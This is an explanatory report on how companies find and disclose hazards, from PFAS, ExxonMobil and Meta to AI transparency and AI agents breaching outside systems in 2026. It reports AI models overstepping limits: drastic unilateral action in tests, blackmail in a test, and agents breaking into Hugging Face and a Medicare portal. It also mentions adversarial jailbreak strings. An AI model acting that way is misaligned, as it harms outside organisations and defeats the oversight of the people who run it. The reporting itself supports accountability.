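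Gaber and colleagues give two figures for how far the public lagged behind, "at least 21 years" and 40 years. Two decades is the safer estimate, because the longer figure seems to run from the laboratory findings of 1970 to about 2011, when an independent panel linked C8 to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other conditions in people. Proving that a chemical causes cancer in people takes far longer than showing that it poisons rats, so the 40-year figure compares two different kinds of knowledge. Some evidence was also public well before 2011. 3M's medical director reported fluorochemicals in workers' blood in a journal in 1980, and researchers published evidence of liver damage and tumours in animals during the following decade.

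Researchers outside the companies might have moved faster if they had been able to buy radioactively labelled PFOA to trace the chemical through the body, but it was not for sale to them until at least 1990.

The internal documents came to light because of a lawsuit filed in 1998 over waste DuPont had dumped in West Virginia. Robert Bilott, the plaintiff's lawyer, obtained them through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant papers. The settlement of a second lawsuit paid for the panel that established the harm to people.

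Since the 1970s, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to tell the EPA about substantial risks from their chemicals. In 2004 the EPA pursued DuPont for failing to do so, and the company settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. At the time this was the largest civil penalty under any American environmental statute. DuPont's revenue from C8 was about $1 billion a year, so the settlement cost it roughly six days of that revenue. A duty to report is weak when only the company knows there is something to report and the penalty for silence is small.

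Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that thirty-nine documents from one lawyer's litigation are a limited source. The documents are good evidence of what the two companies knew, but they cannot show how often either company reported a hazard promptly.

### ExxonMobil's accurate and partly public forecasts

People often tell the story of ExxonMobil and climate change as another case of secret science. Much of the science was in print.

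In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers, 16 in all, from 1977 to 2003. They called a projection accurate if any difference from the warming that followed was within the statistical uncertainty. On the simplest measure, the trend in temperature over time, 10 of the 16 were accurate (63%). Some graphs contained several scenarios, and if each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 were accurate (83%). A second measure, which accounts for the greenhouse gases people actually emitted, gave 75% with both ways of counting.

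That test has a weakness, since a forecaster who draws wide error bars passes more easily. The study therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection with the lazy assumption that temperatures will not change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no change)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%, so their errors were about a third as large as those from assuming no change. The projections from models that its own scientists built or ran averaged 72% to 75%, depending on the measure. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69%.

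ExxonMobil's scientists were as good at projecting global warming as anyone, and they often worked in the open. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed publications, and academics co-wrote nearly all of the company's own modelling. An ExxonMobil spokesman told Scientific American that its climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed and public. He also said that those who talk about how "Exxon knew" are wrong. His point about publication is fair. People in the 1990s could also learn that burning oil warms the planet without seeing ExxonMobil's files, because the NASA scientist James Hansen had told Congress so in 1988.

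The company's public statements conflicted with its own research. An internal memo from 1988 recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. Yet the uncertainty in the company's own projections was about 21%, close to the 16% in independent ones, and its scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

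Disclosure to specialists worked, but ExxonMobil then cast doubt on a hazard that its own scientists had helped to describe. This made correction less likely, though nobody can say how much sooner governments would otherwise have acted. The memos that journalists uncovered in 2015 mattered because they showed that executives had heard the warnings, but they added little to climate science.

Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares. Readers may want to allow for this when judging the choice of quotations, but it matters little for the temperature calculations, which anyone can repeat from documents that are now public. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that ExxonMobil won a New York case, tried in 2019, over whether it had misled investors.

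### Meta's research on its users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, employed researchers to study how its products affected people. In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave the *Wall Street Journal* some of their work. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* (2026) lists the main findings. According to a 2019 presentation on the company's internal message board, Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. A March 2020 presentation reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Four months before the leak, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had described the app's effects on teenagers' mental health as "quite small".

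These figures come from asking people what they thought had affected them, and people can be wrong about that. An experiment gives better evidence of cause, and Meta ran one in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen, called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The result became public in November 2025 through unredacted filings in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other companies. The filings allege that Meta shut the research down after this result, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

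MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* quotes an employee who warned that withholding the findings would be like a tobacco company hiding what it knew about cigarettes. The filings also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not determine whether its products harmed teenage girls. As these reports describe it, Project Mercury tested the effect of leaving Facebook and would not have answered that question by itself.

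*Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (The National, 2025) reports that Meta says it stopped the study, Project Mercury, because the method was flawed. According to Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in Legal Reader, people who already believe that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Stone said the project was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome this problem, and that they could not.

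Stone's objection is scientifically respectable, since researchers can't give a control group a placebo version of Facebook. But the same objection applies to nearly every experiment of this kind, and other researchers have published theirs with a caveat. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and reported a small improvement in well-being in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. The pilot's flaws were a better reason for caution about the result than for saying nothing about it for five years.

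In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of risks to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta denied the accusation.

Some penalties have followed, though not for Project Mercury itself. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed their products and harmed a young woman, and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million. The jurors concluded that executives knew the apps were addictive and failed to protect the youngest users, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A day earlier a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case. Meta's 2025 revenue was $200.97 billion, according to Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark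 verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026), which works out to $375 million about every 16 hours and $4.2 million every 11 minutes.

These sums may grow, because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, or appeals may reduce them to nothing. Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July 2026 and said it would also appeal in New Mexico, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The company maintains that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app, and a jury's verdict on one woman's illness does not settle that scientific question.

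Most of the internal documents that the jury saw in the Los Angeles trial were Meta's, and the Hindustan Times connects this with Meta's larger share of the blame, though the jurors may have had other reasons. A company lawyer could still reasonably conclude that it is safest never to commission research into a product's harms. Hazards that the company would have found and kept secret would then not be found at all. Any rule that punishes companies for what they knew therefore also needs a way to require them to investigate.

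### Making companies register their trials

Drug companies now disclose more than they did when Turner's team first compared the records, and compulsory registration is one likely reason. A company or university enters a trial in a public registry before it has the results, so anyone can see if the results never appear. This removes much of the advantage of withholding them, because outsiders can ask about them without first suspecting a particular hazard.

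The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials, in 2000, but it had little force at first and registrations lagged. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

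Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

| | 12 older antidepressants | 4 newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Years of FDA approval | 1987–2004 | 2008–2013 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative or questionable trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
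| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration | 32% | about 21% |

(The 11% differs a little from the 3 in 36 of the first study because the follow-up counts one more trial as accurately reported and one more as not positive.)

The improvement is large but incomplete. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs, compared with 7 of the 15 that were not positive. Of the remaining eight, six were never published, and two appeared only in a combined paper that used a different statistical method and reported a positive result. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. Journals accurately reported every trial of the two newest drugs.

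Of the 30 trials in the study, 22 have a number in a public registry, and results from all 22 reached a journal in some form. The other eight have no number, and results from six of them never appeared in a journal. This fits the idea that registration gets results published, although the unregistered trials may simply be older, and most of them tested one drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues also warn that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting without any new rules.

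Compliance with the 2007 law has been mediocre. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due on ClinicalTrials.gov, 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government, probably because large companies employ people to deal with regulators, while a university trial may depend on one overworked doctor. By early 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, which Turner and colleagues blame on a lack of political will. Many journals still published unregistered trials.

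The registry covers only trials in people, so DuPont's studies of rats and dogs would not have appeared in it. Neither would Project Mercury, because the law applies only to drugs and medical devices. Even for drugs, the registry records a trial's existence and results, but journals can still prefer studies with favorable results. More than 300 journals now offer to accept a study before anyone knows its results, but Turner and colleagues say that few leading medical journals do so.

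### Reporting mistakes to NASA

Aviation relies on people reporting their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

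The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of things that went wrong. NASA's analysts can contact the reporter for more detail. They then remove identifying information, add the report to a database that anyone can search, and send out alerts about urgent problems. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten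 days, provided that the violation was accidental and the person has a clean recent record.

This arrangement gives people something in return for candour, and it has brought in well over a million reports. NASA also pools the reports, so it can see that six crews from different airlines have misread a confusing chart in the same month, when any one airline might see the problem only once in ten years.

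The system cannot measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people don't report what they see. It also has no power to correct anything. In November 2018, after the first of two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, American pilots used it to complain that their manuals explained too little about the aircraft's flight controls, and the second crash happened the following March. The protection also works better for individual mistakes than for company decisions. A mechanic can report that he fitted the wrong part, but he may never learn that executives rejected a safer design.

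### Why the cases give no rate of concealment

These four well-known cases do not show how often companies hide the hazards they discover. Courts, regulators or insiders brought most of the evidence to light, and they do not expose companies at random. Suppose that companies discover 1,000 serious hazards in their products. The public would hear of five scandals if companies hid 50 of those hazards and one in ten came out, but also if they hid 500 and one in a hundred came out.

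Honest companies are also missing from the historical record. If a manufacturer finds tumours in its test rats and quietly abandons the chemical, there are no injured customers and no lawsuit, and historians have no reason to open its files. Lawyers also look for the most damaging memo, so even a well-documented company may look worse than it was.

The antidepressant studies avoid part of this problem because they start from the FDA's records, which include failures as well as successes, so a rate can be calculated. For the 12 older drugs, journals misreported or omitted 33 of 36 negative or questionable trials. This rate covers only one class of drugs, and only those the FDA approved. Similar figures for other industries would require a regulator with a complete list of studies, and no such list exists for most products.

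### What carries over to AI and biotechnology

The most important similarity between AI developers and these companies is that both see their own test results first and can lose customers over bad ones. Registration might suit some AI safety tests. A developer could record beforehand which dangerous abilities it will test for and what score it would consider worrying. Outsiders would then notice if no result appeared.

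Drug trials are much easier to keep track of than AI tests, however. A trial involves hospitals and hundreds of patients and has a clear beginning. An AI company can run thousands of tests in a week on its own computers, changing the model as it goes, without any outsider knowing. Drug companies also need the FDA's approval before they can sell a drug, which gives them a strong reason to share their data. American AI developers don't need a comparable licence to release a model.

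NASA's bargain should appeal to engineers who have seen something go wrong and fear for their jobs, which whistleblower laws also try to protect. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, which has many airlines and hundreds of thousands of workers. So few companies build frontier models that a colleague might work out who wrote a report even with every name removed. The body that collected the reports would also have to keep some private because they would be information hazards, such as an account of how a model helped someone break into a computer network.

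A biotechnology company developing a medicine has to deal with the FDA before it tests the drug on people, but one modifying a microbe in early research may have no product for the FDA to review. The second company's position is closer to DuPont's in 1970, because the evidence is in its own laboratory and few outsiders would know what to ask for.

Lawsuits are likely to be even less useful for AI than they were for chemicals. It took decades for them to reach the PFAS files and five years for one to reveal Project Mercury. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a court could easily spend years examining a model that nobody uses any more. Outsiders can start testing a public chatbot on the day of its release, an advantage toxicologists lacked with C8, but they cannot test a model that a company keeps for its own use.

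## What outsiders can see of closed AI research

Anyone who suspects a chatbot gives dangerous advice can open an account and test it. But an outsider needs information held by the company to learn why the chatbot gives that advice, how many people have received it and whether the company already knew. Companies publish some of this information, and how much varies by company and by the kind of information.

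The broadest survey is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It asked 100 yes-or-no questions about 13 companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other products build, and about their main models. The university researchers who run the index have scored such companies since 2023. For the 2025 edition, they invited 23 companies to report on themselves, but only seven did, down from 14 the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed on 89%. Each company could then contest its score.

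Disclosing how much water a training run used earns the same single point as disclosing the results of safety tests, so a high total does not mean that outsiders could find a hazard. Some of the individual answers are more useful for that purpose:

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
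| Code for training and running the model | 1 |
| Weights | 5 |
| Results of tests of its abilities | 12 |
| Results of tests of its risks, at release | 4 |
| Names of outsiders hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The companies chose these models or had them as flagships in May 2025. They include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

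### Whether companies have become more secretive

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged about 22 points and lowered the overall average.

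Nine companies received scores in both years. One of them, AI21 Labs, fell slightly to 66. The other eight scored as follows:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the higher scores fit the published average.)

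The average score of these eight fell from about 53 to 47, a third of the headline drop. Mistral's score may also have fallen partly because it reported on itself in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could include facts that outsiders would not have found.

The best evidence of growing secrecy is a company withholding information it used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4. Outsiders lose information in cases like these, though most of it would be little help to someone looking for a dangerous flaw.

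IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more may have more to lose from disclosure. The developers of the models that probably needed the most computing power also reveal the least about how much they used.

### Training data and methods

Access to the training data would let outsiders see what a model could have learned, such as laboratory methods for handling a dangerous virus. It would also let them check whether a reassuring test result is genuine, since a model trained on the test questions may answer them well from memory and then fail on slightly different ones. As the table shows, none of the 13 companies discloses enough to rule this out.

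Knowing how a model was trained can help researchers explain a flaw once someone has found it. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, a researcher would want to know whether the company rewarded it for answers that people liked. Only about half the companies describe the stages of training and what each was for.

Companies have substantial reasons for this secrecy. Authors and publishers have sued several of them over training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, so a list of sources could become evidence in court. Google told Wan and colleagues that attackers who knew its data sources could plant misleading material in them. It also argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, would help competitors and might help someone reverse-engineer its models. IBM evidently judged these risks differently, since it earned every point for data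 and computing power. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary would not settle whether the data included a particular test question.

### Weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine what happens inside it as it answers, or retrain it to see which abilities its safety training conceals. They can also keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat their tests. But a company can change a model that runs on its own computers at any time, so a flaw that researchers report may be impossible to reproduce a few days later.

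Open weights still leave much unexplained. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their main models but disclosed so little else that they averaged only 30 points, while Writer scored 72 with closed weights.

Research on open models can expose flaws in closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to develop strings of apparently meaningless text that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models whose weights they had never seen. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2, so a flaw in an open model is a reason to test closed models, not a substitute for testing them. Researchers who can examine only weaker models will also miss dangers that appear only in the most capable ones.

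Researchers who want to test a closed model mostly use the same interface as paying customers. Five of the 13 companies say they offer researchers free credits. Companies often give trusted outsiders deeper access, but only Amazon and IBM disclose how many people have it.

### Usage records

Some hazards appear only after release. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night for months may come to depend on it, and an hour-long test could easily miss this. The company's logs might show it, but outsiders cannot read them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists several other records that companies keep private, including internal reports of safety incidents.

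Privacy is a good reason not to publish the logs themselves, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Companies could release anonymous statistics instead, and a few have started. Anthropic has published an analysis of how people used Claude in a million conversations. Strauss and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the tool Anthropic built for such work covered people using its own app but not businesses that connect to Claude from their own software. OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its models affect users' mental health. None of the 13 companies gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

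Developers sometimes lack the records too. IBM and Writer say they know little about how their business customers use their models. If a bank's chatbot misleads its customers, the bank may be the only organisation with the evidence.

### What companies study and publish about safety

Despite these gaps, Anthropic and OpenAI usually release a system card with each major new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Some cards are more than 100 pages long and include unflattering results. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 reported that in certain tests, where users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged initiative, the model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of computer systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. However, readers have to take most such results on trust, because only IBM released the code and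 prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

Companies also produce much of the most influential safety research. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more often than that of any of the six universities. Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

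The companies concentrated on work that they can do before release, mainly training models to behave as intended and testing whether they do. Universities paid far more attention to bias, such as a hiring tool that rates equally qualified people differently by race. To see how much research dealt with risks in everyday use, Strauss and colleagues searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas. They divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The percentages here follow from their counts:

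| Area | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
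| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, which are the subject of only 4% of their papers. The share for universities is only slightly higher, at 6%. Companies clearly lag in medicine and misinformation, but they devoted the same small share of their papers to persuasion and addiction as universities did, and twice the share to accuracy. Private ownership therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Universities may neglect these subjects partly because they can't get the usage records needed to study them.

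The eight areas also leave out the dangers that worry many AI companies most. No search term covers biological weapons, and the closest to cyberattacks is phishing. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where companies report many of their tests for such dangers. A keyword search can also miss relevant papers, and the collection is incomplete for Meta. So the 4% is good evidence that companies publish little about certain everyday harms, but it does not measure how much safety research they do.

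### How little AI startups publish

In July 2026, John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research at Stanford University, and his team counted papers from a much larger group of companies, 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion). Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of them (52.4%) had never led a paper. The 16 most productive companies wrote 60% of the papers. A company's value was unrelated to the number of papers it had led, which suggests that investors do not reward publishing.

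Ioannidis had raised the same concern in 2015 about Theranos, a blood-testing company that made large claims without peer-reviewed evidence and turned out to be a fraud. Most unicorns that don't publish are surely honest, and many probably build products on other companies' models and have little research to report. The preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed.

The method also misses blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. The team counted articles and preprints with a company employee as first or corresponding author, 2,077 in all, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article from a Chinese science newspaper. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the newspaper that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims.

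The study covers only unicorns, so it cannot show whether startups publish less than older technology companies. Counts from Strauss and colleagues suggest that some do. Google DeepMind had 969 papers and Microsoft 369, while OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62. These figures do not adjust for the much larger staffs of Google and Microsoft.

### AlphaFold, from open to closed

Google's work on proteins shows how a line of research can become less open as it gains commercial value. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of those molecules. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in July 2021, along with the code and weights. It at first allowed only non-commercial use of the weights but lifted that restriction in early 2022. It also put its predictions in a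 free database, which held more than 200 million structures by July 2022.

AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, including possible drugs, which makes it more valuable to a pharmaceutical company. This time *Nature* published the paper without the code. Scientists could request a limited number of predictions a day from a DeepMind website, for non-commercial purposes, and could not test most drug-like molecules. Hundreds of them signed a letter of protest. DeepMind said it had to balance scientific access against the interests of Isomorphic Labs, its sister company, which develops drugs. In November 2024 it released the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics who applied for them. By then several other teams had begun to build their own versions from the published description, and some of these are free for anyone to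 use.

Outsiders were able to find a weakness in AlphaFold 3 and its imitators because they had access to the models. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) altered the pocket where a small molecule binds to a protein, so that the molecule should no longer bind there. The models often placed it there anyway. This suggests that they rely partly on examples from their training data rather than on the physics of how molecules attract and repel each other. A drug developer would want to know this before trusting a prediction about an unfamiliar protein.

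Nobody outside Isomorphic Labs can run the same test on its latest system. In February 2026 the company reported that its drug design engine was far more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on difficult cases, but it did not release the code or weights or explain the method. The public risk is modest, since a drug the system designs must still pass laboratory and clinical tests. Keeping a powerful biological design tool private could also prevent some misuse, though the company would probably have kept this one private anyway because it is commercially valuable.

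### Why safety research stays unpublished

A company may withhold a method that makes models safer, in which case other companies may waste months reinventing it or release models without it. A company may also withhold evidence that a model is dangerous, and users may then face a danger they don't know about. Outsiders can seldom tell from the available evidence which of the two a company is withholding.

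Current and former employees have confirmed that companies restrict publication. In 2024 Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading AI firms were asking staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers told them that the company had become reluctant to release work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, which fits that account but could also mean that researchers had moved to product work. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished, though this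 does not establish the reason.

Other suggested motives are conjecture. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish fewer results on risks than on abilities because evidence of risk could be used against them in lawsuits. Meta's experience in court makes that plausible, but no AI company has said that it withheld a safety result for this reason. Companies may also fear bad publicity. Anthropic received hostile headlines in 2025 after it disclosed that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test. A rival that ran a similar test and kept quiet would have avoided such headlines, but it is not known whether any did.

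Companies might also keep safety methods secret so that they can sell a more reliable product. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that self-driving car companies kept what they learned about safety from crashes to themselves as a competitive advantage. An AI company would gain most from keeping secret the methods that customers notice, such as ways to stop a model from deleting files. It has less to gain from keeping secret the methods that prevent catastrophes, because a catastrophe would harm everyone and customers have little reason to pay one supplier extra to prevent it.

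Much work probably goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks, peer review can take more than a year, and by then the company may have retired the model. Many experiments fail or show only a small improvement. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's influence on AI, told the Chinese newspaper that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance.

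Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way round a model's safeguards. Others are hard to classify, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn awkward text generators into popular chatbots. A safety team that discovers something similar might reasonably hesitate to give it to every competitor. Sharing the method privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that several large AI companies support, might lead to correction without public disclosure.

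### Models that only the company uses

Internal deployment means that a company uses a model in its own work, before or without releasing it to the public. Employees may ask the model questions, or the company may let it write software and run experiments on company computers. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. Only seven of the 13 companies describe the stages through which they release a model. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not yet use.

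Internal deployment matters more as companies use AI to develop AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues explain that this could bring dangerous abilities before society is prepared for them, but could also speed up safety research. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether AI helps a company's safety researchers as much as it helps the people making models more capable. Chan and colleagues found little data on this.

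Anyone can run public tests of how well a model does research tasks. But these tests mostly involve programming, and a model that passes them may save a real team little time if people have to check and repair its work. Measuring what happens in practice requires the company's internal figures. Google's parent company, for example, reports that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. Outsiders can't check that number or learn how much of the code people rewrote. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show who chose the experiments, which may affect the pace of research more than who wrote the code.

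Chan and colleagues propose several better measures. They think outsiders could feasibly start with two, the number of researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power among uses. The others include how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many of its errors get past human reviewers and how often it tries to subvert the people in charge of it. Companies may not have collected these figures either. A company that publishes them also chooses what counts as an error or a high-stakes decision, and it may choose definitions that overstate its control over its models.

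Automation could make hazards easier for a company to detect, because AI agents leave detailed records of their work and the company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. It could also make detection harder if agents produce more code than anyone can review, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise a mistake. Automation would more predictably reduce disclosure, because employees have often told the public what a company knew, and a laboratory that needs fewer researchers will have fewer people who could do so.

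## How the AI incidents of 2026 were found and disclosed

In 2026, AI agents run by several companies got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. The best-documented cases happened during the companies' own tests and training, and some involved models the public has never been able to use. Outsiders could learn of the danger only when an agent reached their systems, and some did not notice even then.

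### Dates and delays

The table lists the cases with the most certain dates. Each delay is the time from the start of the event to the public statement, and a dash marks an unconfirmed date or delay.

| Who the agents reached (developer) | Event | Who noticed | Developer knew | Affected organisation told | Public told | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 |
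| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September by the Australian government | 97 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April to July | Anthropic | By 30 July | – | 30 July by Anthropic | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| DSEwiki, a German wiki (OpenAI) | – | Outside researchers, and probably OpenAI staff | – | – | 4 September by the researchers | – |

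The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to 18 June, as many reports do. That is the US date; in Australia it was the early hours of 19 June. OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach, though counting from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the notification gives 84.

Meta reportedly disclosed a case on 5 August. Google reportedly confirmed a May case around 19 September, after a press report. Both companies' dates are too uncertain to include in the table.

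### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company announced it three days after the attack ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but says the company did not know which model the system used.

OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report of 26 August, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to separate activity by agents inside its own systems. Staff investigating that alert found evidence that matched Hugging Face's, and on 20 July the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

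In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems, and also said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report, published five weeks later, made clear that an alert about something else had started the investigation, three days after Hugging Face went public. A reader of the first statement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on its own.

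Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Another alarm on 5 July led OpenAI to shut down a compromised system, but the company resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

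OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July what the messages between agents meant. It concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. Some employees had seen part of the problem about six weeks before the attack, though warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight and security teams deal with many false alarms. When someone in a large company notices a danger, the news still has to reach a person with the authority to stop the work.

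### Eighty-three days to an email

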